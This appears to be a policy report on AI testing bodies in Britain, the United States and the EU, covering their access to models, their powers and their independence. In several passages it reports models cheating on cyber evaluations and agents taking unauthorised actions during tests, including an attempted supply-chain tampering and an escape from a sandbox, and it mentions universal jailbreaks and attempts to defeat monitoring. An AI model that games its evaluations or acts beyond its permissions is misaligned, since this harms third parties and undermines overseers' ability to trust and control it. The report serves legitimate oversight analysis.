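| Chemical and biological misuse | Could a model help someone cause harm with chemicals or pathogens? | A study of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools |
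| Safeguards | How easily can users get around a model's protections? | An automated method of attacking the best-defended systems |
| Alignment | Does a model behave as its developer intended? | Tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research |
| Control | Can people supervise a model that is not fully aligned? | Attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally |
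| Autonomy | Could a model copy itself or do AI research alone? | RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills needed for self-replication |
| Human influence | Can a model change what people believe? | Large experiments on persuasion |

To test a model's hacking ability, staff usually put it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and connect it to the tools an attacker might use. In a simple exercise called capture the flag, the model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a more realistic simulation of an organisation's network, where the model must complete a series of steps to succeed.

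Staff must also decide how much computing power the model may use on each attempt. The institute found that raising this limit changes the capability it measures, the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and how fast AI appears to be improving. A low score may therefore mean the testers stopped the model too early.

A high score can also mislead, because a model that finds the answer by a route the testers did not intend gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Staff therefore have to check transcripts of what the model did, and the institute has built software to help them.

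After testing, the institute passes its findings to the developer and to officials. It may suggest fixes, but the developer decides whether to make them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer to Parliament in April 2026 that the findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. Neither statement shows how often developers rejected the institute's advice, which would be the best measure of its influence.

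The public sees only part of this work. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, acknowledged that until then the institute had mainly shared results within government and with AI companies. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help criminals. But outsiders cannot check a test they never hear about, and the institute's blog names far fewer models than it has tested.

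### What the tests have found

The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, evaluated 16 models in its first year. It had evaluated more than 30 by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Narayan still gave the figure as "over 30" in April 2026, which may have been out of date by then.

According to the report, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete some hacking tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. It estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone, measured by how long they would take a human expert, was doubling roughly every eight months.

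Safeguards also improved, but the institute's testers still found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took them about ten minutes in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The better safeguards would stop a casual user and slow down an expert, but a determined attacker could still get past them in a day.

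According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. In a separate comparison of hacking ability published in 2026, the institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

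This gap makes early testing more useful to the government. If a closed model can carry out a new type of attack, officials have perhaps half a year to warn hospitals and banks before anyone can download a model that does the same. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot stop the institute from testing it after release.

The institute's other results in 2026 were mostly about more capable agents:

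- In the spring, it found a significant improvement in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks with many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.
- In May, it reported that the length of tasks models could complete in one set of cyber tests was doubling every few months, and that this growth had sped up.
- In July, its joint evaluation with the US testing centre placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 behind the leading closed American models on hacking.
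- In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install.)

The exact growth rates depend on the choice of tasks and the computing limits, but the growth itself is hard to dispute because later models completed whole simulated attacks that earlier ones could not. The tests were simulations, though, and a real company might notice the attack and stop it.

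### How it hired people and gained access

The institute began testing unreleased models within about three months of its launch, much sooner than new public bodies usually start work. It describes itself as a start-up inside government. It could start without an act of Parliament because it was part of a ministry, and it used the government's computers and security clearances. Technical specialists held senior positions from the start, which probably helped to attract others.

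The people the institute needed could earn far more at an AI company, so it got permission to add a technical allowance to civil service salaries. Its job adverts in 2025 offered the most senior researchers up to about £145,000 a year, roughly half of it from the allowance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that this is high for a civil servant but still less than AI companies offer. The institute also gave researchers early access to models from several competing developers, which no single company could offer.

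Support from the prime minister also helped. Sunak launched the institute at his own summit, and under his successors its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI. A company that refused to cooperate would therefore disappoint the prime minister's office as well as a research team in a science ministry.

The institute's lack of power to punish anyone also mattered. A developer could show it a half-finished model with weak safeguards and get free advice from specialists, without risking a fine or a blocked release because of the results. The institute says that its partnerships give it privileged insight into how companies develop their models. Companies would be more careful about sharing this with an inspector who could penalise them.

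Nobody can tell how much each of these factors contributed. Araujo and colleagues thought that companies also cooperated because they feared stricter enforcement later, and in late 2023 several governments were openly considering new AI laws. Pay and freedom from procedure explain the hiring fairly well, but the access may have owed as much to the political mood of 2023 as to the institute's design.

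### No right to a model and no say over its release

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to hold back new models from the institute until the US had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems first.

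Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). As recently as 8 July, Narayan had assured Parliament that the institute was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

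The White House dropped its request in October, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. The interruption lasted 17 days, long enough for a developer to finish and release a model. Britain regained its access because the White House changed its position, and nothing prevents another interruption.

The institute has no more power over what happens after a test. If it found that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, it could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer could still release the model. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Narayan told developers in October, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". No law on frontier AI required them to comply.

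Ministers have gradually become more open to legislation. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, but did not directly say whether the institute would get such powers. Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords a similar answer that October. Narayan (2026) later promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not commit to compulsory testing.

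Parliament has become less patient with voluntary cooperation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. The committee argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Some campaigners want a separate regulator to handle enforcement.

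### An incident in the institute's own tests

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated in December 2025 that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but by summer 2026 at least one had.

The institute ran 122 hacking tests between 25 and 28 July 2026. In ten of them, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Some of the actions affected people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried and failed to tamper with a real open-source software project. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

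The institute disclosed the incident itself. Its *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' legal news service, reports that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. After detecting the activity, the institute declared an incident and stopped the tests. In October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It later published an investigation into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

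These are reasonable responses, but the institute had good reason to be more careful beforehand. In April, its engineers reported that a sandboxed agent had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. On 21 July, four days before the tests began, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet during a hacking evaluation and broken into another company's systems.

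The incident also raises the question of who should inspect a government tester. British laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens need outside approval and face inspections. No comparable system covers tests of dangerous AI, whether a company or the government runs them. The institute set its own rules and investigated its own failure. It was unusually open about its findings, but Parliament and the public had to rely on that openness.

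### Independence from companies and accountability to Parliament

Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Leung used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Ian Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor.

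These links are useful because few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model well. But testers may be lenient with former colleagues or with a company they hope to work for next. A body that depends on the companies' goodwill also has a reason to avoid offending them, even if its staff have no personal ties to them.

Ministers now have another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic. The October funding package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the institute, which the two companies will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

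The institute's public record suggests it has not been captured. It has published ways to defeat the best-defended systems, reported cheating by frontier models and named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its account of the July incident. It released its unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, while the White House's request was still in force. This is only indirect evidence, though, because outsiders can't see whether it softened or withheld other results.

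Being close to ministers creates a different problem. Until the end of September 2026, Leung helped to run the institute while also advising the prime minister on AI. This gave the institute's findings a direct route to the top of government, but her two roles would have conflicted if its tests had reflected badly on the government's AI policy. She has since become the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to the AI Taskforce, and the prime minister will get a new adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

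Relations with Parliament have been less smooth. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute did not confirm the request until September, and then offered a date when members would be away for the party conferences. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply within about a week and sent a copy to Narayan.

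The delay coincided with the break-up of the institute's department and the incident in its tests. These events may explain the slow answer, but they also gave members of Parliament more to ask about. The committee's later praise suggests the dispute did no lasting damage. Still, no act of Parliament requires the institute to publish an annual account of its tests. The institute answers mainly to ministers, who also control its budget and can change its remit, as Kyle did.

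### The case for testers who do not regulate

The best reason to keep testing separate from regulation is that testers can then be honest about uncertainty. The institute can publish a preliminary result and revise it if testing with a larger computing budget produces a different one. A regulator that blocked a release over the same result would have to defend its choice of tasks and computing limits in court. It might then publish less, or test only for what it could prove.

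The separation also leaves political decisions to politicians. Scientists can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but they have no special authority to decide how much extra risk the public should accept in return for a useful product. The business committee, which wants much stronger rules, agrees that the government should make this decision and that ministers should answer to Parliament for it.

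However, Parliament could require companies to submit their models for testing without giving the institute the power to punish them. The institute would then no longer depend on each company's willingness to take part, and its scientists would still not have to decide whether a model can be released, because someone else would do that.

Such a law would help less with the problem of September 2026. The committee points out that most of the companies building the most advanced models are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model to British customers, but an American company whose government had told it not to share the model might release it in Britain later. British businesses would have to wait, and the institute would still not see the model early.

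Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want the institute to rely less on early access to models. Other governments' institutes and independent testers already use Inspect, its free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could also develop ways to verify what AI agents do and help private testing firms become trusted providers. This would require a wider mandate, and they warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff. The extra £120 million could pay for more technical staff, but they would still need access to the newest models to learn how fast the most advanced AI is improving.

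A legal right to models might also make companies less open with the institute. Lawmakers can require a company to provide a model by a certain date, but would find it much harder to make its engineers explain an unfinished safeguard or admit what worries them. The institute gets some of this information now because companies find its advice useful. If its visits became compulsory, a cautious company might send its lawyers and hand over only what the law required.

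## The US testing centre, from AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Like the British institute, the US testing centre examines frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory basis. The British institute got more money and moved closer to the prime minister, but the US centre stayed in a standards agency on $10 million a year and lost two directors in 2026. In June 2026 President Trump put the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps to protect government networks, in charge of deciding which models have the most dangerous hacking abilities.

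### An institute inside a standards agency

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST measures the accuracy of face recognition software, for instance, and writes cybersecurity guidance that is mostly voluntary for companies. NIST does not license AI models or fine their makers.

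Congress founded NIST but passed no law to create the institute, so a later commerce secretary could rename it, change its tasks or close it. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* lists Elizabeth Kelly as director from February 2024 and an initial budget of $10 million in March. By December 2024, more than 280 organisations had joined the institute's consortium.

In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on risks. By the end of the year, the American and British institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results.

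In 2024 the institute also set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its members came from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. At that point the NSA, an intelligence agency, was helping a civilian institute with testing. By mid-2026 the NSA led testing for hacking, and NIST was one of the bodies it consulted.

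### The new mandate of June 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) without needing a vote in Congress. The centre took its current name, CAISSI, after Trump's September 2026 order on terminology.

The centre dropped "safety" from its name but still tests AI systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It also helps write guidelines, compares American systems with those of adversaries, and looks for backdoors (hidden ways to control or sabotage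 a system) in foreign models.

The evaluations are supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. This wording favours harms that testers can already show, like working attack code, over those that are hard to demonstrate in advance, like people losing control of an advanced system. The centre may still study loss of control, since the list only gives examples, but Britain explicitly kept that risk in its institute's remit.

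A presentation by NIST (2026) in March gave the centre five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing can serve all of these aims, but an organisation that helps to promote American models abroad has a reason to play down their faults, much as the budget office does with the government software it wants agencies to adopt.

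### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first limited access to selected organisations. The government now needed people who could test such models. That month it hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, as the centre's new director, but he held the post for only days.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the director, Burns, was fired. The reason is less certain. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) recounts that unnamed sources told The Washington Post that officials had pushed him out because he used to work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. If so, the administration made it harder to recruit staff, because many people who can test frontier models, including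 several leaders of the British institute, have worked for AI companies.

The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On 5 May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the agreements cover research as well as testing before and after models are released. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives. The Miami Herald reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

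A day before the announcement, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had been discussing a different plan. Under that plan, the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The Commerce Department took part, but the White House did not name the centre among the participants, according to Сизов. Fall resigned the same month, after about three months in the job. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*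 (Collins, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason. The centre still had no permanent director in early November.

### The halt to public reports

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies implemented a new executive order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions.

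Congress asked for an explanation in August, according to ABC News, but the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already taken up the matter in June. Its *CAISI Letter* (2026) described NIST's experts as a trusted resource for American AI companies and praised the centre for showing the public how leading Chinese models compared with American ones. This is a good argument for publication even from the administration's point of view, because secret results cannot persuade a foreign buyer to choose an American model.

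The halt was not complete. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, a week after the newspaper's report. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July. The centre has also continued to publish guidance on methods. In November it issued advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation. NIST also asked for comments, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task.

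The Associated Press therefore overstated the pause when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both Chinese models, so the pause may have applied only to reviews of American ones, though no official has described it that way. Those reviews would be harder to replace, because outsiders can test an open-weight Chinese model themselves, whereas only a few organisations see a closed American model before its release.

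### The reported move to the White House

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An unnamed White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's dismissal.

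Two former officials, who also spoke anonymously, later gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, in which the White House connection was informal. Both reports describe the White House taking more control, but it is unclear from them whether anyone had formally changed jobs. The centre is still officially part of NIST.

An informal arrangement could be worse than an open transfer. If a report on an American model never appeared, Congress would not know whether Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios or Cairncross had stopped it, and each could blame the others.

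### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reportedly caused the halt. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. Much of the order is about defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks, and its third section sets up a process for testing the models most capable of hacking.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified benchmarks to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which the government would designate a model a "covered frontier model". CISA protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

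| Task | Who does it | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified tests and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted, through the commerce secretary |
| Decide whether a model is a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and the Pentagon | Not named |
| Design the voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted, through the commerce secretary |
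| Choose trusted partners for early access | Developers together with the government | Not named |

NIST can therefore comment on the design of the tests but, unlike Kratsios and Cairncross, has no guaranteed say when the NSA's director judges a particular model. This would help explain the reported move to the White House, because if the centre's senior officials worked for those two men, their technical advice would have a direct route into the NSA's decision.

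If a developer trains a model that can break into a well-defended company network, the developer can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA's director decides that it is, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as a power company that wants to fix its systems before criminals get similar tools. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

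The developer can refuse to take part, because the order does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. The government would have to protect the developer's trade secrets. Both the tests and the threshold are secret, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will pass the threshold. Agencies may, however, share their assessments with developers.

The order leaves much of the testing to CAISSI, which leads the unclassified evaluations and can test for biological and chemical risks. But these tests can also require classified knowledge, and the order created no comparable process for them.

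CISA may also struggle to do its share. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. These losses make it more likely that the NSA will dominate a process that three agencies are supposed to run.

### A framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. An official said that this met the order's deadline and that talks on next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not release the framework or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

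The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had become urgent in September, when the White House made its request about the British institute.

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The order rules out a legal licence, but developers had recently seen the government use export controls against one of them. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in mid-June Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the government placed them under export controls on national security grounds. The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions by the end of the month, when Lutnick said he was satisfied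 with Anthropic's security plans, according to Сизов.

Commerce is also the testing centre's parent department, but a different bureau within it controls exports. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary test would probably still consider what happened in June. In one respect this is worse for companies than a licensing law, which would normally include published criteria and a way to appeal.

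The secrecy has also led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy and the allegation that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption. It is much easier to establish that secrecy makes corruption possible, as the allegation claims, than that corruption has occurred.

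The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, making the scores meaningless, and some questions might reveal flaws in real systems. These reasons do not apply to the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts or whether a company may show its model to an ally.

### Money and staff

The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News. It is the same amount the centre started with in March 2024, before it had tested an unreleased model. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that budget would cover 40 people, well under half the British institute's technical staff, with nothing left for computing power.

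The centre has done a lot with this money. It had completed 40 evaluations by May 2026, which compares well with the 30 or so models the British institute had tested, although one model can go through several evaluations. Its location probably helps, because the leading closed models come from American companies that want to stay on good terms with their own government. But a small team cannot test each model very thoroughly and would have trouble keeping up if several developers released models in the same month. Google DeepMind alone released four in seven weeks that autumn.

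OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company has an interest in this, because it could show customers a favourable result from a respected federal tester and argue that individual states don't need to run their own tests. OpenAI may still be right about the budget, but its interest is a reason for Congress to fund the centre from taxes rather than from the companies it tests.

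Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that even a budget as large as the British institute's might not give the centre the authority to do its job. The centre is supposed to coordinate other federal agencies on AI risks, but no law requires those agencies to cooperate.

### A standards body

NIST's main advantage is that companies and politicians from both parties have reason to trust it. It has long published its methods, so others can repeat its measurements and find mistakes. It also has no secret operations to protect and does not run the president's negotiations with AI companies.

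The centre's weakness is its distance from the people who make decisions. Lutnick, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were among the officials involved when the White House first responded to Mythos, according to a Politico report that Transformer cites. The centre's director is two steps below Lutnick, with NIST's director in between. A finding that a new model can attack banks might therefore reach Bessent late, or only in summary.

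Being part of NIST also protected the centre from politics less than NIST's reputation suggests. Lutnick rewrote the centre's mandate, and the administration removed a director within days. NIST's neutrality comes largely from its habits and staff, and political appointees can override both.

### An intelligence agency

The NSA already has the resources to test a model's hacking ability, including secure computers, staff with security clearances, and experts who know how real attackers work. It can include a secret software flaw in a test without revealing the flaw to criminals. It can also compare a model with the tools that foreign governments use, which NIST's staff might not be allowed to see.

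However, the NSA's early access is no more assured than anyone else's, because good secure facilities do not help a tester whose government is in a dispute with the developer. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June that parts of the agency could no longer use Mythos 5, one of the most capable models.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign systems as part of its work, so a model that finds new security flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. The agency therefore has a reason to keep such a model, or the flaws the model finds, to itself for longer than the public would want. Outsiders would struggle to tell if that happened.

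Mingyan Liu raises a more basic objection in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank. Liu argues that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it. If the benchmark contains an error, no outsider has both the expertise and the access to catch it. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital network that the government turned down could not tell whether it had failed a test or lacked connections.

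Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

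The second change would cost little and is hard to object to. The first would help, but it would take time, and a 30-day limit leaves little of it. The research centres are also more independent of developers than of the Pentagon, which funds several of them. They would be well placed to find a technical mistake in the NSA's tests, but less likely to tell the NSA that it was keeping a model for its own purposes.

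### The White House

The administration's complaint about coordination is plausible. The Commerce Department, the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Director all have a role in testing or responding to advanced models, and only the White House can settle disputes among them. Some supporters of the move also think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, according to ABC News. The British institute benefited similarly from being close to the prime minister.

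Critics fear that the White House would alter or suppress findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that it has changed a result. But Trump asked the companies to police themselves in September, and his Super Intelligence Force has been negotiating with them since. A bad test result in the week of a signing ceremony would be awkward for the officials involved, and the current arrangement would let them delay it without telling anyone.

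An administration in conflict with one developer might also press the centre for a harsh report on that developer's models. Given the allegation about Burns's dismissal, a company could suspect this even if the testers were fair. Developers might then become more careful about what they showed the centre, which would make voluntary access work badly.

### A body with its own statute

In 2024, committees in both houses of Congress approved bills to authorise the institute or a similar centre in statute, but neither bill became law. One expert thought a more recent bill, described in Transformer, would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

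This may understate the benefits of a law. Congress could require the centre to publish its results within a fixed time after a model's release, with classified details removed. It could also require the NSA's director to consult the centre before each designation. These changes would not make the centre a regulator, and they would have helped in 2026, when its staff could only wait for instructions.

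A law would do less to protect the director's independence. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress may no longer be able to create a testing agency whose head the president cannot dismiss.

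Garcia and Singh therefore want private auditors to do the testing under federal oversight. A clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, collect fees from companies that chose to join, and assign an auditor to each company. Under Trump's accord with six developers, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor, who has a reason to keep the client happy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also suggested moving the work out of government, to an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers.

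Private auditors would be harder for a president to control, but they could not fully replace the government's testers because most would lack access to secret intelligence on weapons and cyberattacks. They would be better suited to routine checks of a company's safeguards than to initial testing of a model that might be able to attack a power grid.

The best arrangement for the United States is probably to leave the centre in NIST, give it a statute and a larger budget, and let the NSA run only the tests that have to be secret. The White House would receive the results at the same time as the developer but could not block their publication. This arrangement depends on Congress funding the centre every year, since the National AI Initiative Office faded despite having had a statute since 2021.

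## The EU AI Office, which both tests and enforces

The EU AI Office has powers that the British and American testing centres lack. It can demand documents from developers, test their models, order them to withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies but had not announced any model evaluations, orders or fines.

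### Part of the European Commission

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, enforces many of them against companies and negotiates trade agreements. In January 2024 it set up the AI Office inside one of its own departments rather than as a separate agency. Under the AI Act's definitions, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The Office's staff ultimately work for Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty.

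The Office's tasks are set by law, so a commissioner cannot cancel them, whereas British ministers were able to absorb the Office for AI. But Article 88 of the act lets the Commission organise the work as it likes, and the Commission decides how many people do it.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff, six units and two advisers. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of those 40 have technical backgrounds. The British institute, by comparison, has over 100 technical staff.

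A second unit handles regulation and compliance. The other four cover robotics and AI research, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life sciences. The Office also helps start-ups, promotes the use of AI in industry and represents the EU's approach abroad. It therefore combines the roles of a central AI office, a testing institute and a regulator of companies.

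The AI Office's current budget is hard to establish. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it at €46.5 million in 2025, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The article compared this figure with the British institute's founding budget, so it may be a starting allocation rather than a yearly budget. Since July 2026 the AI Act has required the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but it names no amount.

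### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce them. Every developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

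Article 55 places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who have to test these models, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The Office's main powers are in four articles of the act.

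| Power | Article | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | The information is necessary to assess compliance | The Commission |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | The documents were not enough, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board of national representatives |
| Request measures, up to withdrawal or recall | 93 | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission |
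| Impose a fine | 101 | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently | The Commission, after hearing the developer |

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A developer also risks a fine for refusing access to its model, ignoring a request or giving misleading answers.

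The Office's access to a model can include its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft procedural rules added model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and hosting infrastructure. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, asked for "significant improvements" to that draft. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover the choice of independent experts, the protection of confidential information and a developer's right to see the case file.

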